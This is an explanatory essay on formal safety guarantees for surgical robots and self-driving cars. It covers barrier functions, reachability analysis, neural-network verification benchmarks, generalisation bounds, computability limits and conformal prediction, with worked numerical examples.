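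Suppose h is the distance from a surgical tool to an artery and α is 4 per second. The tool is 2 millimetres away, and the controller commands a speed of 10 millimetres per second towards the artery and 6 sideways. The condition limits the approach speed to 4 × 2 = 8 millimetres per second, so the filter reduces the 10 to 8 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At half a millimetre, the limit is 2 millimetres per second.

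This version assumes that the tool adopts each new speed at once. If it responds after 50 milliseconds and can brake at 200 millimetres per second squared, then stopping from 10 millimetres per second takes

10 × 0.05 + 10²/(2 × 200) = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 millimetres

If a designer raised α to 20 so that the robot slowed down later, the tool could keep its full speed until it was half a millimetre from the artery. The tool would then cut at least a quarter of a millimetre into the artery. One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance from h, so that h is the distance left after an emergency stop. If the measured position may also be wrong by a millimetre, the tool needs a margin of 1.75 millimetres. More than half of that margin is due to measurement error, which a better controller can't reduce.

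Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, applied such a filter to cutting early tumours out of the lining of the gut. A surgeon has to remove each tumour in one piece so that a pathologist can examine it, so the barrier keeps the cutting tool at least a set distance from the tumour's centre. The team gave a simulated robot cutting paths that ran through the forbidden zones, and the filter kept the tool out of them in three scenarios with one or two tumours.

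Their theorem requires the robot's speed controller to correct its errors at a rate greater than α, which rules out the kind of mistake in the example above. Meeting that requirement will be harder on a real robot. Tendons move the tip of the endoscope, so the tip doesn't follow the motor exactly and its speed is difficult to measure. The team also gave the software the position and size of each tumour, which a real system would have to estimate from camera images.

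*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a barrier to keep a learned suturing robot inside an ellipsoid from the start of each stitch, so that it can't pull the needle hard enough to tear the tissue. The barrier doesn't ensure that the stitch is in the right place. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) filters the combined commands of a person and a robot's software, so neither can bypass the limits. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies barriers to driving, with road boundaries of any shape.

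### The flaw in a skull-base surgery robot

One instructive proof in surgery concerns a robot for operating at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, and the robot turns the force of the surgeon's hand into movement. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat virtual boundaries. The tool moves freely in the middle, slows down near a boundary and stops when it reaches one.

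An early version kept the tool inside the boundaries during experiments, but it slowed all movement near a boundary, including movement away from the boundary. The designers changed the rule so that the robot reduced only motion towards the boundary, subtracting part of that motion nearby and all of it at the boundary. When several boundaries were close, the software applied the correction for each in turn. The designers knew that the calculation behaved irregularly where boundaries met at acute angles, but not whether this mattered in practice.

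In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) tried to prove the new rule safe. They first proved it safe for a modelled robot that reacts instantly to a single boundary. But the real software took up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, long enough for a tool moving at 60 millimetres per second to cross a slow zone one millimetre deep. They therefore redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path until the next cycle and act before the tool reached the boundary. They then proved this design safe for one boundary.

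With several boundaries, the proof failed and produced a counterexample that tests with boundaries at right angles would not have revealed. Suppose two boundaries meet at 60 degrees, and the surgeon slides the tool along the first one into the corner at 10 millimetres per second. In the corner, the software subtracts the motion towards the second boundary, which is 8.7 millimetres per second. The remaining motion takes the tool across the first boundary at 4.3 millimetres per second.

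The repaired controller multiplies the tool's velocity by a scaling factor instead of subtracting from it. A tool 0.1 millimetres from a boundary and approaching it at 10 millimetres per second would travel 0.182 millimetres before the software could respond again, so the controller multiplies its velocity by 0.1/0.182, or 0.55. This shortens the movement without changing its direction, so correcting for one boundary can't push the tool through another. To let the tool move freely away from a boundary, the controller slows it only when its path leads mainly towards one.

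The team proved that the repaired design is safe for any number of boundaries at any angle. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. This virtual boundary design has had a safety proof since 2013, although Kim and colleagues criticise virtual boundaries for lacking formal safety guarantees.

The proof uses a simplified model that treats the ratio of speed to force as constant, although the real robot varies it so that the surgeon can switch between fast and fine movements. The proof also assumes that the robot has the tool's correct position, so it doesn't cover registration errors. Nor does it cover boundaries that move with an organ, which soft tissue would require.

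### Computing every state a car could reach

Using a barrier function requires finding a suitable h, whereas reachability analysis starts from the equations of motion and computes every state the system could reach within a given time. If none of those states is a collision, the plan is safe. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every system. Practical tools therefore usually compute a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. If this larger set avoids every obstacle, the car will too. Otherwise, the plan may still be safe, but the tool can't confirm it.

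Suppose a self-driving car measures the position of the vehicle ahead to within half a metre and its speed as 9 to 11 metres per second. Suppose also that the vehicle can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3. After one second, the vehicle has moved between 5 and 12.5 metres, so with the position error its front bumper could be anywhere in a stretch of 8.5 metres. After two seconds, it may have stopped after 5.1 metres or travelled 28 metres, so the stretch is about 24 metres long. A few seconds later, the possible positions would fill most of the road.

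Driving software deals with this growth by repeating the analysis many times a second. It accepts a new plan only if the plan ends in a stop that avoids every position the other vehicles could reach. If it can't verify a new plan in time, the car carries out the stop verified in the previous cycle. By induction, the car always has a safe stop available, provided that others behave as the model allows. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), checking during the drive is attractive because every traffic situation is unique, so modelling all of them in advance is nearly impossible. Researchers have demonstrated such checks for automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX.

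The amount of computation an exact analysis needs grows very quickly with the number of variables. A car can be described by four variables: its position in two directions, its heading and its speed. If the software divides each into 100 values, it has 100 million combinations to examine. A second car adds four more variables and raises the total to 10¹⁶. A surgical arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes twelve variables and 10²⁴ combinations.

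Engineers can avoid the grid by describing the reachable states with simple shapes. A box in twelve dimensions needs only 24 numbers, an upper and a lower limit for each variable. But it usually contains many states that the arm can't reach, and the excess tends to grow with each step of the calculation, so the robot stops for dangers that don't exist. Barrier functions avoid this calculation once somebody has found h. *BarrierIK* cites versions that handle hundreds or thousands of limits at once.

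### Verified planners with learned components

A modern planner may be a neural network with millions of neurons, but tools for verifying networks can handle only a few hundred, according to Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. They therefore verify the much smaller neural controller that steers the robot along the planner's proposed paths. They compute every state the robot could reach while following a path with this controller, and keep the safe paths in a library. During operation, the robot chooses paths from the library, imitating the original planner whenever that is safe. The method improved safety for simulated ground robots and quadcopters and for a real wheeled robot, without retraining the planner. They have not tried it on a road car.

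The checker that Lin and colleagues built to supervise a language model also uses reachability analysis. For each proposed manoeuvre, it computes the car's reachable states and removes those that break the traffic rules or overlap with positions other vehicles could occupy. The guarantee covers anything other drivers do that fits the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models, so it does not cover a driver who breaks one of those rules.

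Another kind of supervisor is a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. Engineers can compute one in advance by treating driving as a game against an opponent who always makes the worst possible move. The shield forbids any action that would let the opponent force a collision. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends this method to observations that arrive late. A late observation doesn't show exactly where everything is now, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with it. Cano Córdoba tested this in a driving simulator and also built a shield for automated parking that uses probabilities for a pedestrian's movements instead of assuming the worst.

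In all three designs, the proof covers a small component that supervises a large one. This is sensible because large programs are hard to verify even without neural networks. Bensalem and colleagues report that traditional verification methods struggle with ordinary software of several thousand lines. The supervisor also has a simpler task, since it only needs to find an action that avoids a collision, while the planner has to find one that gets the passenger home. But a supervisor without its own sensors shares the planner's perception errors.

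### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a driving planner. Each system would come with a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as a network that generates driving video, is Level 1. A model that human experts have fully audited is Level 3, and one proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws is Level 4.

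Critics object that nobody can prove the model matches the world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says the programme only shifts the developer's problem to showing that the world model is accurate enough. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly which threats to worry about. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

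One commenter on the essay replied that physicists do have a complete account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever exists. Another objected that the essay attacks a stronger claim than the programme makes. The essay imagines simulating every cell of a human body to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless, but the programme proposed to check narrower questions.

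The appeal to physics doesn't help a surgical robot much, because the laws of physics alone don't determine where a particular patient's artery is. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics is insufficient, and that facts about the starting conditions have to come from observation. Their better argument is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also recommend describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set, as RSS does for every braking rate of the front car up to B.

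They also give a formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula allows up to a 3.5% chance of a violation every hour. For the formula alone to support the EU's figure of one death per ten million hours, ε would have to be below about three in a trillion. Most modelling errors don't kill anyone, so the true risk of death would be much lower than the formula's bound, but the proof can't establish how much lower.

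The critics are therefore right that a proof doesn't remove the need for evidence about the world, but it can make that evidence easier to collect. If a theorem rules out a kind of collision whenever its assumptions hold, the rate of those collisions is at most the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail. Suppose the only RSS assumption that ever fails is the limit on how hard the front car brakes, and it fails once in 100,000 miles. The car then hits the vehicle ahead at most 1,000 times per 100 million miles. That bound is too high to be useful, since human drivers have about 190 reported crashes of all kinds over the same distance. But if recordings show that the car was close enough for the harder braking to matter in only 1% of those cases, the bound falls to ten. Engineers can estimate both numbers from ordinary driving, without waiting for a crash. The method fails only for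 assumptions that nobody wrote down or measured.

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme of this kind, has moved away from physical machines. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it, and Dalrymple led it at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in business and in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme now puts more effort into its general tools and is shifting the main focus of its applied work towards cybersecurity. Software is easier to prove things about because a proof can describe the exact program that runs, whereas a model of a car or a patient is always a simplification.

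### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such progress could make verification substantially easier. The team that worked on the skull-base robot wrote the script for its 156,024-step proof by hand. An AI system could do much of that work and repeat it whenever the software changes. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI to get the proof right. Making proofs easier to write could also allow more realistic models that include the tyre friction and sideways movement Strauss and Mitsch left out.

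The checker confirms only that the theorem follows from the model. It doesn't test the model's assumptions, such as that cars brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If the AI also writes the model, those assumptions may contradict each other. Suppose one line states that the car can always brake at 4 metres per second squared, and another that it can never brake harder than 3 on a wet road. No wet road satisfies both lines, so the checker will accept a proof that the car never crashes on a wet road, whatever the controller does.

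A reviewer can guard against this by asking for an example of a drive that satisfies every assumption and a demonstration that a bad controller crashes in the same model. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem that RSS distances are minimal provides some of this evidence, because it shows that cars in their model collide if the permitted gap is any shorter.

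## Verifying neural networks, and the limits of what training can guarantee

Verification tools examine the neural network itself, whereas a proof about a controller usually treats any network beside it as something to supervise. The tools try to prove that every input in a given region produces an output within a permitted range. A run can end in a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region whose output falls outside the range), or a timeout.

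### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose a developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3. The claim is true because y's maximum is 2, which it reaches, for instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x₂, which prevents them from reaching 2 at once.

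Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, and this proves the claim.

To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, a tool needs a third technique, branch and bound. It first splits off the inputs where x₁ + x₂ is negative. There the first ReLU is exactly zero, and the line above the second ReLU gives a bound of 2. For the other inputs, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂, but the bound is still 3, so the tool splits them again by the sign of x₁ − x₂. In one of these pieces y is exactly 2x₁, and in the other it is x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so three pieces are enough to complete the proof.

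### Why exact answers can take so long

Each neuron that can be either positive or negative within the region may double the number of pieces. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a tool discard most of them early, but no known method does so for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution.

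*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a neural network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. One clause might be "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is one minus the sum of all such terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output is zero if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0.

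NP-hardness describes the worst case, and particular cases can be much easier. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables and time limits averaging about 100 seconds.

### What the tools can handle

The competition takes place every year, and its organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN first among seven tools. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 others. The tool combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs mainly on graphics chips.

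In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That rate overstates its ability, because nearly a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). The table gives its results on some of the other problems.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
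| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 1.5 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photo classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
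| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster on small networks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, which produce turn advice for pilots avoiding another aircraft, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. The winning tool now checks many of these properties in about two seconds.

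The safety certificates are the most useful entry for robots. A certificate is a network that acts as a control barrier function, and the tool has to prove that the machine never leaves the safe set from anywhere in the state space. Designers often struggle to find such a function by hand, so it helps if a network can learn one and a tool can then prove it correct. But these tasks had at most six state variables, while a surgical arm with six joints has twelve.

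The traffic-sign result suggests that high test accuracy does not guarantee robustness to altered images. The most accurate of the three networks recognised 96% of German test signs. Each case allowed every pixel to change by up to a set limit, which ranged from 1 to 15 units. The winning tool found a change that altered the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any case safe.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network trained this way correctly labelled 84% of the test photos in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The winning tool proved that for 66% of the photos, the label was correct and changes of 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter it. When the training aimed at changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57% and the proven share to 35%. An accuracy of 57% is too low for a detector in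 a car, even if its answers are stable.

Verification tools can give wrong answers. Five of the 13 tools gave at least ten answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Some errors may go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed cases where they could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "safe" every time would probably have scored just as well.

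Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to output a proof that another program can check. Such proofs would matter even more for tools written by AI. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors, was developed over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Rounding causes a further gap, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the chip in a car rounds every intermediate result. An output proven to be just inside the limit could therefore end up just outside it. The developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the car needs.

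### The networks in cars and surgical robots

The VGG-16 result is compatible with the limit of a few hundred neurons that Nath and colleagues gave for verification tools, because the difficulty depends heavily on how many neurons the input region leaves undecided. A region covering small changes to one photo may leave few undecided. But a robot's controller needs a proof over a wide range of positions and speeds and over many control cycles, with the uncertainty from each cycle carried into the next.

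Verification tools can handle only tiny input regions for cameras. One 2026 benchmark covered indoor robots that recognise objects while the camera moves. The winning tool solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. An endoscope in a breathing patient moves much further between frames.

The newest robot software is also far larger. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. The openly available OpenVLA, from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, built for driving, has about 10 billion. Both rely on transformers. The winning tool left 77 of 200 problems unsolved on much smaller transformers; OpenVLA has about 90,000 times as many parameters as those. A full-HD colour image contains 6.2 million numbers, 41 times as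 many as the VGG-16 input, and a car has several cameras.

Verification is also harder when one network instructs another in language. In SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, a slight change in the image could switch the first network's instruction from placing a clip to cutting, and the second network's movements would then change completely. A verification tool would have to account for every instruction the first network might produce anywhere in the region. No tool in the competition attempted anything like this.

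### No formula for a pedestrian

Even if verification tools could handle networks of any size, proving that a detector never misses a pedestrian would require defining the set of images that contain one, and nobody can write that definition as a formula over pixels.

For images, researchers mostly verify local robustness instead. They take a photo that a person has labelled and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. A successful proof rules out failures caused by changes that small to that photo. But when a car is moving, many pixels change by more than that between frames, so a proof about one frame does not cover the next.

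Enlarging the region can make the specification require a wrong answer. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the road behind them by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. If the region allows every pixel to change by 10 levels, it also contains a picture of the same road with nobody on it. A network that passed the check would have to report a pedestrian on that empty road.

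In surgery, an image may not contain enough information to identify a structure. The main bile duct is defined by what it connects, and tissue may hide those connections. Two patients can present nearly identical views of different structures, in which case no function of the pixels is reliably right for both. Surgeons therefore clear tissue until they can see the critical view of safety. A robot would have to do the same, because a better network can't recover information that the camera didn't capture.

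One partial solution is to describe images using a second network that generates them. In a benchmark from Stony Brook University, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tool must then prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all distances and surroundings in a small range. This region has five dimensions instead of thousands, and an engineer can interpret it. On networks with up to 68 million parameters, the winning tool proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

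Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that when the generator is asked for a vehicle at ten metres, the image shows one at that distance. The two networks in this benchmark were also trained together, so they may share errors. As with any simulator, a developer would have to measure how much the generated images differ from real ones.

Verification is most useful where the inputs have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu, whose five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. A car's planner that receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds is a reasonable candidate if it is small enough, and so is a network that limits how hard a surgical robot pulls on a suture. A robustness proof can expose fragile behaviour in the perception software that produces the list, but it can't show that the software identifies objects correctly.

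### What a generalisation bound promises

Training on enough examples might provide a guarantee even if nobody can specify the right answer for every image. A generalisation bound is a guarantee of this kind. It uses a network's results on the training data to set an upper limit on its failure rate on new cases.

Suppose training chooses one of M possible networks using n independent examples from the operating conditions, and the chosen network makes no error on any of them. A network with failure rate p gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−pn). The chance that at least one of the M networks is that bad and still gets everything right is at most M times as large. Setting M × e^(−pn) to 5% gives, with 95% confidence,

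G ≤ (ln M + 3)/n

where G is the failure rate of the chosen network. If M is 1, the logarithm is zero and this is the rule of three.

In practice M is enormous. A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 5.5 million. After a million training images without an error, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.5 on the failure rate, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take 1.8 billion images without an error, and lowering it to one in a million would take 5.5 trillion.

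Mathematicians have replaced the raw count with finer measures of how flexible a network is, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity, both of which Kutyniok mentions. These can shrink the bound a great deal, but usually not enough when the harm is rare. Even if somebody showed that training effectively chose among networks that 10,000 bits can describe, a bound of one in a million would still take 6.9 billion training images. Establishing the same bound by testing a finished network on new images would take 3 million.

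The formula is more helpful for detecting misuse of a test set. If a developer tries 1,000 versions on the same test cases and releases one that made no errors, M is 1,000 and the multiplier rises from 3 to 9.9. With 998 clean operations, the developer can then claim a failure rate below 1% instead of below 0.3%. This assumes that the developer finalized all 1,000 versions before testing began. If the developer adjusted later versions after seeing earlier results, even 9.9 may be too low, and the only safe course is to collect new cases.

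### Good networks that no algorithm can find

In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) found a more basic limit on training. They studied how to reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, as when an MRI scanner measures less to save time. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes the scanner, e is noise, and y contains fewer numbers than x. Standard methods choose an image that fits the measurements and is mostly zeros in a suitable representation.

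They proved that networks which solve this problem exist. They also proved that, for any whole number K above 2, there are families of such problems with three properties:

- No training algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half, even if it uses random choices.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but it may need any amount of training data.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data, which can be as little as one example.

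A simplified example shows why. Suppose an algorithm has to find the x₁ and x₂ that minimise |x₁| + |x₂| while satisfying ax₁ + bx₂ = 1, where a and b are both close to 1. If a is slightly above b, the answer is close to (1, 0). If b is slightly above a, it is close to (0, 1). The algorithm reads a and b digit by digit and has to answer after a finite number of digits. If it has read 1.000000 for both, the next digit could make either one larger, so whatever point it gives, one of the two possible answers is at least 0.7 away. Reading more digits doesn't help, because a and b can still match on every digit the algorithm reads before it answers.

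Colbrook and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples from a family for which they had proved that an accuracy of 0.1 was impossible. The errors were about 0.26 and 0.30, and making the input data about a million times more precise left them almost unchanged. In another family, where an accuracy of one in a million was impossible, the errors were 1.5 and 3 in a million.

This matters for surgical robots because many of them plan from scans. Colbrook and colleagues describe a stable network that almost entirely erased a detail that was absent from its training images. They also cite a 2019 competition in which networks that scored well on image quality missed small abnormalities in MRI scans. If the erased detail were an artery, the robot could plan a path through it, and every later check against the plan would pass.

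They also give an algorithm that, under conditions MRI typically meets, computes stable networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. So the theorem still allows reliable reconstruction in some cases, but a developer has to show that their problem is one of them.

According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the network's architecture in advance produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, even for a certain small network, no algorithm can perfectly minimise the training error. That theorem is about finding the best weights, but a network with slightly different weights may still compute nearly the same function.

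### Computability and rounding

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure: either no algorithm solves the problem, or a correct solver exists but no algorithm can learn it from data.

Classification often fails in the first way. Suppose a car must decide whether the gap ahead is at least 40 metres, and the true gap is exactly 40. A program can measure the gap to any number of digits, but the next digit could still put it slightly below 40, so the program can never be certain that the gap is large enough. The general theorem is that a classifier is computable only if, for every class, some procedure eventually confirms each of its members. Few interesting classes of real numbers meet this condition. The team also proved that no algorithm can predict in general when an approximate solution will go wrong, and that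 no single learning algorithm can recover every network with real-valued weights from examples.

One proposed way around this limit is different hardware. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, compare digital computers with an idealised analogue machine that stores real numbers exactly. Such a machine could compare a and b in the example above in one step, and it can solve some inverse problems that digital computers can't. But noise in real analogue circuits would make it hard to distinguish two voltages that differ in the tenth digit. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledge that analogue computing has no accepted mathematical model and that its tolerance of errors would have to improve.

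Rounding is a simpler way around these obstacles. A camera outputs whole numbers, typically from 0 to 255, and a chip stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* proves that the obstacles disappear when the problem itself is rounded in this way. With a finite number of possible inputs, a program could in principle store the right answer for each one. The paper also proves that some of the obstacles disappear even for real numbers if the learned network is allowed to be slightly inexact.

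That doesn't make the task practical. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs had 8 bits, a chip that evaluated a billion combinations a second could check all 1.1 trillion in 18 minutes, but the number of possible full-HD colour images has about 15 million digits. Rounding removes the limits on what an algorithm can ever do, but verification is still NP-hard.

The paper also cautions that no algorithm can decide in every case which rounded value faithfully represents the original quantity. This limit hardly matters for a gap within a millimetre of 40 metres, because the safe distance should already include a margin for measurement error. It matters more if a small difference in the input calls for a completely different action, as when a robot must decide which of two ducts to cut.

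### What this means for one finished network

In a University of Cambridge article about the 2022 journal version of his work, Colbrook says that many AI systems are black boxes, which is a problem in areas where people need a guarantee. He is right about guarantees for training. The theorems show that no training procedure succeeds on every problem in certain broad classes, and nobody can tell from the procedure alone whether a given product belongs to one of those classes. A developer therefore can't have its training method approved once and then release the resulting networks without examining each one.

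An assessor, however, has a single network with fixed weights. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but engineers still prove that a particular brake controller finishes each cycle on time. Similarly, a tool can search for instability in one ReLU network. The network divides the region around any given image into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function that a computer can maximise. The search may take too long, but Turing's proof doesn't rule it out.

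The theorems also don't rule out a statistical test of the finished network, which doesn't depend on how training produced the weights. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok accept that self-driving cars could prevail by improving accident statistics without such a mathematical guarantee, although they expect disputes over liability when a car whose decisions nobody can explain injures someone. The test still needs the correct answer for every image. No formula supplies it, so people have to label the images or use better sensors to find it.

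## Bounding perception errors and falling back safely

Nobody can yet prove that a car's software will recognise every pedestrian, or that a surgical robot's software will recognise every duct, but engineers can limit the effects of an error while the machine is running. The software can give a range of possible answers instead of a single one, and a simpler controller or a person can take over if it encounters something unfamiliar.

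### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's answer into a range, or a list of labels, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. For example, if a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the developer accepts a range that misses the true distance in 5% of cases (α = 0.05), the chosen probability is 95%.

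1. The developer collects n cases that the network never saw in training and measures the true distance in each. Here n is 199.
2. Each case gets a score that grows with the error, such as the difference between the estimated and true distances.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Since 200 × 0.95 = 190, q is the 190th smallest score.
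4. In use, the software reports the estimate plus or minus q. If q is 3 metres and the estimate is 40, the planner assumes that the vehicle could be as close as 37.

The coverage theorem states that

P(the range contains the true distance) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any order of the 200 is equally likely. As *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, the new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It falls among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces a large q and a range too wide to be useful. The width also depends on the choice of score. In object detection, *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and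 Perception* (2025) used a learned score to cut the width of the ranges from 102 pixels to 51 at the same 90% coverage.

Strict allowances need a lot of data. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the minimum number of calibration cases for an allowance of α as (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for 5% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer cases, the required score is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite.

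The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 199 cases, there is a 46% chance that the developer's set gives coverage below 95%, and about a 4% chance that it gives less than 92%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 95% should use the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th. An assessor should ask for this stricter threshold, because a product has only one calibration set.

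### From frames to hazards

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% per frame means about 108 errors an hour. Scattered errors may do no harm, because the tracking software keeps a record of where a pedestrian was in the previous frame. But the same error rate could also mean 108 errors in a row, which last 3.6 seconds, and a car that fails to detect a child for that long can kill the child.

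A developer can address the hazard more directly by calibrating on whole encounters. Each encounter's score is the largest error in any of its frames, counting only errors in the dangerous direction, such as overestimating the distance. This takes 199 separate encounters, because successive frames of one drive are too alike to count as separate cases. Even then, with a 5% allowance, a car that meets 100 pedestrians an hour would have about five encounters an hour in which the range is wrong at some moment. The developer still has to find out how often such an error leads to a collision.

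Errors also add up when a machine relies on several predictions at once. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted ranges for the direction and distance an instrument would move next in videos of pituitary surgery. Each range was meant to contain the true value 70% of the time. The direction ranges did so in 69.8% of cases and the distance ranges in 67.9%, but both did in only 43.8%. Correcting for this raised that figure to 67.8%, but widened the direction range from 112 degrees to 212, more than half a circle. The team calibrated the ranges on six patients and tested them on four, so the coverage for another hospital's patients is uncertain.

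### Coverage for each scene or patient

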